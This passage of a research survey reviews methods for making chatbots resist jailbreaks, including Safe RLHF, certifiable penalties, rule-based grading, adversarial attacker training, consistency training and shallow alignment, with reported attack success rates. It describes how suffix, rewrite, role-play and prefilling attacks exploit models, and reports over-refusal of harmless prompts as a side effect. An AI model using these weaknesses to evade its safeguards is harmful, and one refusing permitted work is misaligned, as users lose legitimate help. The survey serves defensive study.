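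The researchers first wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of zero or less. They limited the average cost instead, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every answer. So although usefulness can't offset harm in the labels, many safe answers can offset a few harmful ones in the average. This matters for jailbreaks, which may be rare in training. Suppose that 10% of prompts are jailbreaks that draw harmful answers with a cost of 5, and that the answers to the other 90% have a cost of −4. The average is −3.1, so the policy meets the limit and the multiplier falls, even though one answer in ten is harmful.

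Later methods have tried to tighten the limit or simplify the training. Chittepu and colleagues tried to shift the whole distribution of harm scores. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires the policy to meet the limit with high confidence, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with a form of supervised learning. The paper's own method applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the chatbot is writing, without changing its parameters.

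### How much the separation contributed

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model trained to follow instructions, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. This is a large fall, but Alpaca's high initial rate left a lot of room for improvement.

The test prompts included a set written to cover the 14 harm categories, prompts from public datasets, and a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so many were plain harmful requests. The red-team prompts included real jailbreaks, such as role play and harmful instructions hidden among other commands, but the 2.45% covers all the test prompts together. The researchers had aimed these attacks at the models from the first and second rounds and then used most of them in training, but did not adapt them to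 the finished model.

Each of the three rounds also brought new answers, and the later ones brought red-team prompts, so the reward was not the only thing that changed. A comparison within the first round is more informative. The researchers took the same answers, asked labellers for a single overall preference, and trained a chatbot with ordinary RLHF. That chatbot became much more helpful but improved far less on harmlessness than the version with separate scores. Label quality also fell, with the researchers' approval rate in spot checks dropping from at least 90% to below 80%.

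The adjustable multiplier seems to have helped too. The researchers tried seven fixed weights on the harm score, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one aim but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than *Safe RLHF*. GPT-4 judged which of two answers was better in these comparisons. The results support the claim that a chatbot learns from a separate harm score, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

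### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

The adjustable multiplier can be unstable, and it weakens whenever the average looks safe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace it with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \ell\big)$$

They fixed $\lambda$ at 20. "Certifiable" refers to a theorem about this objective. If helpfulness scores never exceed $R_{\max}$ in absolute value, the best policy goes over the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ whenever $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$. The proof also assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. Without that assumption, $\lambda$ has to be twice as large.

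The guarantee is much weaker than its name suggests, because it covers only an ideal policy's average cost over prompts, as scored by the cost model. If helpfulness scores could reach 10, a $\lambda$ of 20 would let the average cost exceed the limit by 0.5, which is half of the cost model's 0-to-1 scale. Averaging still hides rare harms. With a limit of 0.5, a batch with one answer scored 1 and three scored 0 averages 0.25 and incurs no penalty.

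For their second change, Pandit and colleagues trained a new cost model by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 answers that people had labelled safe or unsafe, without any comparisons. The data included jailbreaks and harmless answers containing alarming words. They argue that comparisons distort *Safe RLHF*'s cost model, since $K$ answers yield only $K$ safety labels but $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. A safe answer that labellers often compare with an even safer one could then get a positive cost, and in their example five answers are enough.

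The argument doesn't apply to the loss in *Safe RLHF*, which counts both safety marks again for every comparison, so the number of marks counted grows with the number of comparisons. With the marks counted this way, the safe answer in the example gets a cost of −0.45, which is on the correct side of zero.

In their retest on 1,000 answers from *Safe RLHF*'s own test data, the older cost model called 422 of the 466 safe answers unsafe, while the new one classified 97% of all the answers correctly. These results imply that the older model was right 58% of the time, but *Safe RLHF* reported between 85% and 96% for its cost models. Reading the scores with a different cut-off could produce such a gap. If something like that happened, the baseline in the later experiments may also have been weaker than it should have been.

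### What counted as a jailbreak

On 120 jailbreak prompts that neither chatbot had seen, the chatbot trained with the new method gave 106 safe answers and the *Safe RLHF* chatbot gave 22. The new cost model judged the answers and had also been used to train the first chatbot, so the result could partly reflect that chatbot learning to give answers this model rates as safe.

Human evaluators judged a second test, on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. They found unsafe answers to 17 prompts (8.5%) for the new method and 86 (43.0%) for *Safe RLHF*. Pandit and colleagues also trained the two intermediate versions, each with only one of the changes, and had both people and WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judge the answers:

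| Cost model | Objective | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| *Safe RLHF* | Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed penalty | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Replacing the cost model alone raised the share of safe answers by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points if we treat the two sets of answers as separate samples. This is fairly direct evidence that a better harm score can make a chatbot safer. The new cost model had a different base model, different data and a different loss, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. *Safe RLHF* had found that a cost based only on a safety classifier worked much worse than one that also used comparisons, but here a pure classifier did better. The jailbreaks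 in the new training data, or the safety training Llama-2-7B-chat had already received, could explain the reversal.

The benchmark probably did not test jailbreaks in the sense of disguised requests. The paper's example of a jailbreak is a plain request to describe money laundering. JailbreakBench's core dataset has 100 plainly worded harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts, in ten categories, and keeps attack prompts separately. The 200 prompts in this test, 20 in each of ten categories, match that layout. If they are the same prompts, half are harmless, and the failure rates on harmful requests could be up to twice as high as reported. Some of the cost model's training prompts also followed JailbreakBench's design. In any case, the evaluators used fixed prompts and did not adapt attacks to the new defence.

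### Grading answers against a written policy

Written rules are another way to separate safety from helpfulness. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), researchers at OpenAI break their safety policy down into simple statements about an answer, for example that it criticises the user for asking. Another language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. Rules then specify which answers are ideal, less good or unacceptable for a given type of prompt. The researchers add the resulting score to that of a reward model trained for helpfulness.

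This approach saves a lot of labelling. Apart from the policy, it needs only a set of prompts and a model that can produce the kinds of answers the policy describes. But it depends heavily on which model does the grading and on the grader's instructions, which needed repeated revision. OpenAI's grader was a model trained only to be helpful, which identified forbidden content more precisely.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, introduced later in 2024 for its reasoning models, also teaches the policy to the chatbot. The chatbot first trains on examples whose reasoning refers to the relevant parts of the policy. Then, during reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the policy scores its answers. OpenAI tested the method on a public collection of known jailbreaks as well as plain requests, but those jailbreaks predated the defence. The reward was also not the only change, because the first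 stage had already trained the chatbot to apply the policy.

In 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions training with GPT-5. The method grades what an answer contains instead of whether the chatbot refused. It multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal that scored zero for helpfulness would also get no reward, so the grader gives credit for explaining the refusal or suggesting a safe alternative. OpenAI designed this mainly for requests with an unclear purpose, such as chemistry questions that could come from a student or a bomb-maker, so its tests focused more on those requests than on disguised or adapted attacks.

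### Four grades for a reasoning model

A chatbot that writes out its reasoning can reveal harmful details there even if it refuses in its final answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the reasoning as well. GPT-4o gives up to one point each for recognising the risk in the reasoning, avoiding harmful content, reaching an answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful, safe advice. The reward is the sum of these points. Before training, a different model writes guidelines for each prompt covering the risk, the harmful content to look for and the appropriate advice.

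The instructions for grading harmful content give half a point for avoiding the risk, and another half only if the answer is useful within safe limits. A harmful answer gets nothing, so usefulness can't offset harm within this grade, though it could still partly do so in the total score. A chatbot that wrongly classifies a request as harmless in its reasoning and then complies may still earn points for consistency.

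Sun and colleagues tested the finished model on AdvBench under three published attacks. GCG searches for adversarial suffixes, while in PAIR and TAP another language model keeps rewriting the request. The figures are defence rates, the share of attacked requests on which the attack failed:

| Attack | TARS | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 | SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
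| GCG | 84% | 89% | 84% | 96% |
| PAIR | 96% | 94% | 84% | 98% |
| TAP | 98% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Average under attack | 92.7% | 93.67% | 86.67% | 97.33% |

These tests used real jailbreaks, which succeeded 2.67% of the time on average, compared with 6% to 13% for the rival methods. Most of the advantage over TARS and RealSafe-R1 comes from the suffix attack. All three methods did equally well under TAP. The rates for individual attacks are all whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 requests. If so, the 7-point lead over RealSafe-R1 on suffixes could be due to chance.

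Sun and colleagues don't say whether they generated the attacks afresh against each model. This matters because a suffix or rewritten request that worked on another model is a much easier test than one optimised against the defence itself. They also don't describe any attack designed to exploit the new training method. The training data included jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, so the model had already seen some jailbreaks.

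The comparison with rival methods can't isolate the effect of the reward, because *SAVeR²* also added a short warm-up on examples of safe reasoning, selected prompts of moderate difficulty, mixed in mathematics and coding problems, and adjusted each training step so that safety updates would not damage reasoning ability. A better test removed one grade at a time from the reward used to train a 7-billion-parameter model and kept the rest of the method. It clearly showed that changing the reward affected how well the chatbot resisted jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak, a set of 250 jailbreak prompts written by language models, the full version had a defence rate of 98.4%. The rate fell to 66.4% without the grade for harmful content, 89.6% without the one for recognising risk and 93.2% without the one for consistency.

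A single score for harm may improve final answers almost as much as four grades do, though, and the extra grades appear mainly to improve the reasoning behind those answers. The researchers also trained models with a single reward for whether the response was safe. With GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that *SAVeR²* builds on, the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 99.2% on WildJailbreak, slightly above the full method. On another set of harmful requests under PAIR, it scored 94.6% and the full method 100%. The largest difference was on a test of whether the reasoning correctly identified the risks, where the single-reward model scored 27% and the full method 78%.

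### When the scorer is wrong

How well a separate harm score protects against harm depends on how well the model producing it detects harm. Pandit and colleagues' cost model approved 898 of their chatbot's answers to 1,000 prompts, but human reviewers found 56 of those unsafe, about one in 16. Among the answers it approved from the *Safe RLHF* chatbot, which had not trained against this cost model, reviewers found one in 11 unsafe.

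Surface wording can cause a cost model to rate a safe answer as harmful or a harmful one as safe. The cost model in *Safe RLHF* gave a positive cost, meaning harmful, to a firm refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical, apparently because of those words. Training on such a score would discourage a good refusal. A harmful answer in bland language may be rated safe, and that error is more useful to an attacker.

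Labels also raise problems. *Safe RLHF* required labellers to check answers against 14 harm categories and rank them twice, where ordinary RLHF needs one ranking, and only 70 of about 200 candidate labellers passed the entrance test. Some found it hard to judge helpfulness and harm separately, so the researchers wrote guides explaining the distinction. A safe-or-unsafe label also doesn't show how bad an unsafe answer is, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons don't capture severity either, so a separate cost model can still score a catastrophic answer as only slightly worse than a minor offence.

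Developers must also decide how much harm to tolerate and how heavily to penalise it. When Pandit and colleagues raised their fixed penalty from 20 to 30, all the answers fell within the cost model's safe region, but many became much less helpful. With a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreaks remained unsafe. Even when the multiplier adjusts automatically, someone has to set the limit it enforces.

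Written guidelines can make a grader more accurate. In *SAVeR²*, they reduced GPT-4o's average error against human scores from 0.158 to 0.101 on a scale of 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, the error fell from 0.279 to 0.201. The trained chatbot still averaged 97.5% across two safety tests with Qwen2.5-7B as the grader, compared with 98.7% with GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 72.5% when it answered the same prompts itself.

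A chatbot can therefore become safer than its grader, perhaps because grading is the easier task. The grader is given the finished answer and a description of the risk, so it doesn't have to recognise a disguised request unaided. The model that writes the guidelines still has to do that, and if a jailbreak misleads it too, the grader will check for the wrong risk.

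## Which preference pairs are used for training

DPO trains a chatbot on prompts, each with a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Developers can change all three without changing the loss. The answers can come from the chatbot being trained or from other models, and the prompts can be plain requests or include jailbreaks. These choices greatly affect how often the finished chatbot helps with harmful requests.

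### Answers from the model itself or from other models

To avoid the work of comparing answers, developers can build preference data by labelling a strong model's answer as chosen and the answer of the model in training as rejected. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that chatbots trained this way were far less safe than chatbots trained entirely on their own answers.

One study gave six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same supervised fine-tuning. It then ran DPO on 10,000 pairs, using the same PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and varying only the source of the answers. In three versions of the training data, the rejected answer came from the model itself, and the chosen one came from GPT-4o, a larger open model or the dataset's human-preferred answers. In three others, a reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool written by the model itself, by all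 six models, or by eleven models including GPT-4o. A final version used the dataset's original human-labelled pairs.

The researchers then gave each chatbot 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
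| Human-preferred, own | 51% | 64% | 31% | 56% | 69% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, own | 53% | 56% | 30% | 52% | 66% | 66% |
| Larger model, own | 47% | 50% | 33% | 62% | 69% | 68% |
| Pool of six models | 39% | 26% | 3% | 17% | 45% | 40% |
| Pool of eleven models | 25% | 30% | 4% | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| Human-labelled pairs | 22% | 27% | 4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| All own | 10% | 16% | 1% | 3% | 27% | 29% |

Training on the model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models. The pattern was similar with prompts from HH-RLHF. With general-purpose prompts, the source of the answers made almost no difference to scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

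Training on a model's own answers works much better than direct pairing with a stronger model for all six models. Its advantage over the eleven-model pool is less certain, because it is three points or less for three of the six and depends on using GPT-4o as the judge. The researchers also tried a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no standard refusal phrase. By that measure, the eleven-model pool was best or tied for best on every model. For Mistral v0.3, attacks succeeded 12% of the time with the pool and 68% with the model's own answers. GPT-4o is probably the better judge, because a keyword check misses refusals with unusual wording.

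A more serious limitation is that the AdvBench requests contained no jailbreaks. The table therefore shows how well each chatbot learned to refuse harmful requests, which is a poor predictor of whether it still refuses when someone tries to jailbreak it.

### Surface cues and unchecked labels

The researchers think that answers from different models are too easy to tell apart. GPT-4o's answers differ from a small model's in many ways that have nothing to do with safety. A model can reduce the DPO loss by making text in GPT-4o's style more likely and text in its own style less likely, without learning much about which requests to refuse.

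The training curves fit this explanation. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, but fell slowly when the model's own answers were. A pair with almost no loss barely changes the model, because DPO weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. This weight falls from 0.5 when $g$ is 0 to 0.007 when $g$ is 5.

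To measure how distinguishable the answers were, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier to separate chosen from rejected ones. It separated the GPT-4o pairs almost perfectly, but its scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped in the self-written pairs. Across all the models and datasets, attacks succeeded least often when the answers were moderately hard to separate. Safety was worse again when the answers were nearly indistinguishable, perhaps because those pairs contained too little information about harm.

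The researchers could not find the cue responsible. They took the version with human-preferred and self-written answers, which had an attack success rate of 51%, and removed possible cues one at a time. The rate was 49% after matching the answers' average length, 60% after removing formatting artefacts, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt.

Two versions in the table allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same human-preferred chosen answers and differ only in the rejected ones. The average success rate is 56.5% when the rejected answers are the model's own and 25.7% when they come from the human-labelled pairs. Both answers in a human-labelled pair came from closely related models, so style would have been less useful for telling them apart.

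But wrong labels could also explain this difference. Direct pairing always treats the model's own answer as the worse one. All six models had already been fine-tuned on safety data, so some of their own answers were presumably refusals, and DPO would have made those refusals less likely. The human-preferred answers were also a problem, since *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* found that most of those it checked in PKU-SafeRLHF were unsafe. A reward model that compares the answers can avoid some of these mistakes. To separate the two explanations, one could pair another model's safe answers only with those of the trained model's own answers that are known to be harmful.

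### Adding jailbreaks to the prompts

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center used pairs of this kind for a different purpose. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* examines how efficiently DPO can protect a finished chatbot from jailbreaks. The team collected 2,949 harmful requests on 27 topics and applied 20 styles of attack to them, producing a dataset of about 62,000 prompts called Egida.

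Four chatbots answered the training prompts: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. Each chatbot's unsafe answers became the rejected answers in its preference pairs, and safe answers from two unrelated models, Mistral 7B and Phi 3 Small, became the chosen ones. This gave between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per chatbot.

The researchers grouped the topics into nine categories, trained on six and tested on the other three. They also used 11 attack styles for training and nine others for testing. They used Llama Guard 3, an earlier version of Meta's Llama Guard 4, to judge the answers. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 78% of the time, slightly more often than the reviewers agreed with one another.

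Attack success rates on the unseen topics and styles fell by 10% to 30%, apparently in percentage points. For the most successful style, the rate after training was about 5%. Mixed-source pairs can therefore make a chatbot much safer, at least when the chosen answers are safe and the rejected ones harmful. This weakens the case that mixing sources was the whole problem in *More is Less*. However, the two studies are hard to compare because the Egida models had already been through extensive safety training and their new training prompts contained jailbreaks.

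The amount of data mattered more than its variety. Most of the improvement came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also trained models on 1 to 12 attack styles and 1 to 6 topic categories. Greater variety sometimes lowered the attack success rate, but not significantly.

This is surprising if mismatched generalization causes many jailbreaks. The model may learn something general from any disguised request. Or the test attacks may have been too similar to the training attacks, since both sets included role play and variants of one published method, ReNeLLM. The tests also used existing attacks without adapting them to the trained models, so they don't show that variety is unnecessary against an attacker who does adapt them.

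Model family mattered more than size. The larger models were initially safer, but the small Llama model became safer than the large Qwen model after training on only 1,000 pairs. The researchers found nothing in the companies' technical reports to explain the difference. The styles that worked best also varied between models, even within a family, so attack data collected from one chatbot may miss another's weaknesses.

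The Llama models were also more prone to over-refusal. With nearly 4,000 pairs, the larger one refused over 20% of requests from OR-Bench, a test set of harmless requests that look harmful. In an extra experiment with 50,000 pairs, the smaller one refused up to 35% of them, and up to 70% of a harder subset. The large Qwen model's refusal rate stayed stable even with 100,000 pairs. Developers therefore can't choose one amount of data that suits every model.

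### An attacker that keeps supplying prompts

A fixed dataset can't respond to a chatbot's weaknesses as training changes them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, therefore trained a second model, the attacker, alongside the chatbot. The attacker rewrites each HH-RLHF prompt in eight ways. Each rewritten prompt $x'$ gets the score

$$R(x') = \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x')}{\pi(y^+ \mid x')} - \alpha \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x')}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x')}$$

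where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the chosen and rejected answers from the dataset. A high score means that the rewritten prompt makes the chatbot favour the rejected answer. The attacker then trains with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring rewrite to its lowest-scoring one. The chatbot trains with DPO on the highest-scoring rewrite, with the same two answers as before, and the cycle repeats.

The score comes from the models' own probabilities, so the method needs no separate judge of harm. With $\alpha = 1$, the score is Xie and colleagues' reward gap with the sign reversed. The best results came with $\alpha = 0.2$, which gives less weight to the reference model's behavior.

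Because the answers stay the same, the experiment tests the effect of the prompts. The table gives attack success rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct. The column for model rewrites covers attacks that another language model wrote without examples. False refusals are harmless XSTest prompts that the chatbot refused.

| Training | Plain requests | Model rewrites | Rewrites with examples | Suffixes | False refusals |
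|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 46.3% | 43.8% | 67.5% | 20.0% |
| DPO on original prompts | 32.5% | 33.0% | 33.8% | 58.8% | 29.3% |
| DPO with a fixed attacker | 31.3% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 31.6% |
| DPO with an evolving attacker | 11.3% | 16.0% | 23.8% | 41.3% | 40.9% |

Training on prompts rewritten by a fixed attacker gave about the same results as ordinary DPO, whereas using an evolving attacker lowered every success rate by at least 13 points. Including attacks in the training data thus seems to help more when the prompts target the chatbot's current weaknesses. The suffix attack still succeeded 41% of the time, though the attacker in training had written only ordinary rewrites.

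Some of the improvement may come from over-refusal. The chatbot trained with the evolving attacker refused 41% of the harmless prompts, twice as many as before training. The gains were also much smaller on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was safer to begin with. On that model, rewrites with examples succeeded 13.8% of the time after training with the fixed attacker and 6.3% after training with the evolving one, but suffix attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time in both cases.

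Later methods include harmless requests in the contest. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), the attacker tries to make harmful requests look harmless and harmless ones look harmful. A judge model compares two of the chatbot's answers and picks the more helpful one if the original request was harmless, or the one that offers the better safe alternative if it was harmful. The chatbot therefore loses if it refuses everything. Paulus and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B became more resistant to attack while keeping or improving its general abilities.

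Two methods from 2026 still train the chatbot against an attacker but don't use preference pairs. *MAGIC* (2026) trains both models with GRPO, which has a model write several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Its training data has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also use GRPO in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, and report that the resulting chatbots were about as safe as those from earlier methods. A good supply of attacks may therefore matter more than learning from pairs, although neither study was designed to separate the two effects.

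Such a supply can become repetitive, because the attacker is rewarded for repeating whatever works and its training does little to encourage exploration. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker produced increasingly similar attacks, and that two recent techniques did not prevent this. They warn that the chatbot may then be less robust to other kinds of attack.

### The same prompts without a rejected answer

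Consistency training is a more direct way to separate the effect of the prompts from that of preference learning. It uses the chatbot's own refusal of a plain request as the correct answer when the same request appears inside a jailbreak.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) built between 830 and 1,330 such examples for each of five Google models. Their jailbreaks used role play, added text before or after the request, and hid requests among harmless ones. In the main method, which I call imitation below, ordinary supervised fine-tuning teaches the chatbot to give its original refusal to the disguised request.

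The researchers also ran DPO on the same disguised requests, with the refusal as the chosen answer and the chatbot's harmful answer as the rejected one. Both methods use the same prompts and target answers, but only DPO uses the rejected answers.

The table gives attack success rates on ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests that the researchers applied jailbreaks to. It also gives the share of harmless but suspicious-looking WildJailbreak prompts that each chatbot answered.

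| Model | Attacks: before | Attacks: DPO | Attacks: imitation | Harmless: before | Harmless: DPO | Harmless: imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95.2% | 88.6% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 93.3% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% | 20.8% | 33.7% | 98.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 5.6% | 11.0% | 97.1% | 76.2% | 89.4% |
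| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 98.1% | 63.8% | 73.1% |

Imitation reduced the attack success rate almost as much as DPO did. Averaged over the five models, the rate fell from 72% to 7% with DPO and to 11% with imitation. On WildGuardTest, which contains jailbreak attempts labelled by people, both methods lowered the average from 48% to 16%. DPO also caused more refusals of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, although that test had only 105 prompts.

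In this experiment, most of the gain came from training on disguised requests with a suitable refusal. The rejected answer added little, probably because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, so making a refusal more likely already makes compliance less likely. Preference learning may still be needed, because consistency training can only extend refusals that a chatbot already gives to plain requests, and those may have come from preference training. Irpan and colleagues had to remove examples where the chatbot complied with the plain request, since training on them would have taught it to be consistently unsafe.

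Refusals written by another model can also work. Using refusals from an older Google model instead of the model's own lowered the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 33.7% to 3.9% for Gemma 3 4B, but raised it from 2.9% to 11.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Self-written answers may matter less when training includes no rejected answers to contrast them with.

The tests used both jailbreaks seen in training and new ones. The published rates combine the two, so they can't show how much of the protection extends to new attacks.

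### Consistency training under adaptive attack

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tested this kind of training against an attacker that could adapt. They suspected that imitation teaches a model to memorise particular refusals. In their alternative, the chatbot writes its own answer to the disguised request, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, evaluates every token. For token $y_t$, training reduces

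$$\delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{disguised}) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{copy}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{plain})$$

Suppose the chatbot gives "Sure" a 60% probability as its first word and the copy gives it 1%. The difference in natural log probability is about 4.1, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the chatbot gives "Sorry" 10% and the copy gives it 90%, the difference is −2.2, and training makes "Sorry" more likely.

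Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests disguised as role play or fictional scenarios, and tested on other requests. For the adaptive test, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each finished chatbot. Each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests, and an attack counted as successful if any of those attempts worked.

| Model | Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | MATH-500 score |
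|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 0.0% | 16.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Own answers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitation | 4.1% | 12.0% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Own answers | 0.0% | 1.2% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Imitation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Own answers | 1.1% | 0.0% | 88.4% |

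Imitation stopped almost all the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker still succeeded on 12% to 17% of requests to the Qwen models. Training on the chatbot's own answers nearly eliminated these failures. Imitation's perfect result on gpt-oss-20b means little, because that model could no longer solve most mathematics problems either. Training on the chatbot's own answers also made the Qwen models less capable, despite the paper's title. Qwen3-8B lost about 22 points on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and Qwen3-4B got noticeably worse at following instructions.

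The newer method also had more varied training in this comparison, which may explain some of its advantage. For the Qwen models, it sampled eight answers per prompt, while imitation used a single fixed refusal per prompt. The newer method also made more passes through the data.

Even the adaptive attacker started from examples of the same role-play and scenario attacks that the chatbots had trained on, so the test covered new requests and new wording but not suffixes, encodings or multi-turn pressure. Han and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO or RLHF, so it is unknown whether chatbots trained on preference pairs built from the same prompts would have withstood this attacker as well.

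## How the training loss shapes refusals

A chatbot can train on well-chosen preference pairs and still learn refusals that depend almost entirely on the first few words of its answer, which researchers call shallow alignment. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) first described it, mainly in Llama 2 and Gemma chatbots. Qi and colleagues compared each chatbot with its pretrained version token by token. On harmful requests, the two differed greatly over the first few tokens of the answer and hardly at all after that.

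Training can produce a whole refusal by changing only the opening words, because even a pretrained model tends to continue "I cannot" with the rest of a refusal. But if the response starts with "Sure, here is", the chatbot continues much as the pretrained model would, which prefilling and suffix attacks both exploit. This problem remains unsolved. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), which tries to build safety into pretraining, calls deep alignment "an open challenge".

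A chatbot's internal state can still indicate that an answer is harmful well after the answer has begun. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally introduce a chatbot's turn partway through its answers. The model's internal state at those tokens distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers got longer. Ordinary safety training doesn't make the chatbot use this information to stop.

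### How the training signal is divided over an answer

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues that the training objective itself makes alignment shallow, however good the data and optimisation are. The proof uses a version of RLHF's penalised objective that minimises expected harm instead of maximising reward.

Let $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ score a complete answer from 0 to 1, and let $h_t$ be the expected harm once the first $t$ tokens are in place, averaged over the ways the chatbot might continue. Each token changes this expectation by $\Delta_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$. The harm of an answer with $T$ tokens is therefore the expected harm at the start plus all the changes:

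$$\mathrm{Harm}(y) = h_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t$$

Whatever the earlier tokens were, $\Delta_t$ averages to zero, because $h_{t-1}$ is already the average of the values that $h_t$ might take.

Training follows the gradient of expected harm. A standard identity says that this gradient is the average of $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ times the gradient of the answer's log probability. That second factor is a sum over tokens of $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, known as the score function, which gives the change in the parameters $\theta$ that would make a token more likely. Multiplying the two sums pairs the change in harm at every position $s$ with the score function at every position $t$. If $s$ comes before $t$, the change in harm is already fixed and the score function averages to zero. If $s$ comes after $t$, the change in harm averages to zero. Only the pairs with $s = t$ remain:

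$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

A position therefore contributes to training only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected harm. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which the harm is certain. Beyond this point, no token changes $h_t$, so the covariance is zero.

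Suppose an answer has three tokens. The first is "Sure" or "Sorry", with equal probability. After "Sorry", the answer is harmless. After "Sure", the second token makes the answer harmful 90% of the time and turns it into a refusal 10% of the time. The third token affects only the style. If each choice has its own parameter, the log-odds of the more harmful option, the gradients are:

| Token | Expected harm before it | Expected harm after it | Gradient |
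|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.45 | 0.9 or 0 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225 |
| Second, after "Sure" | 0.9 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
| Third | 1 or 0 | Unchanged | 0 |

The first token gets five times as much training signal as the second. As "Sure" becomes rarer, the second token gets even less, because the chatbot rarely says it. If training follows these gradients until "Sure" has a probability of 1%, the chance of a harmful answer after "Sure" falls only from 90% to 81%. The chatbot then gives a harmful answer 0.8% of the time in normal use, but 81% of the time if an attacker supplies that word.

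### Why a perfect reward is not enough

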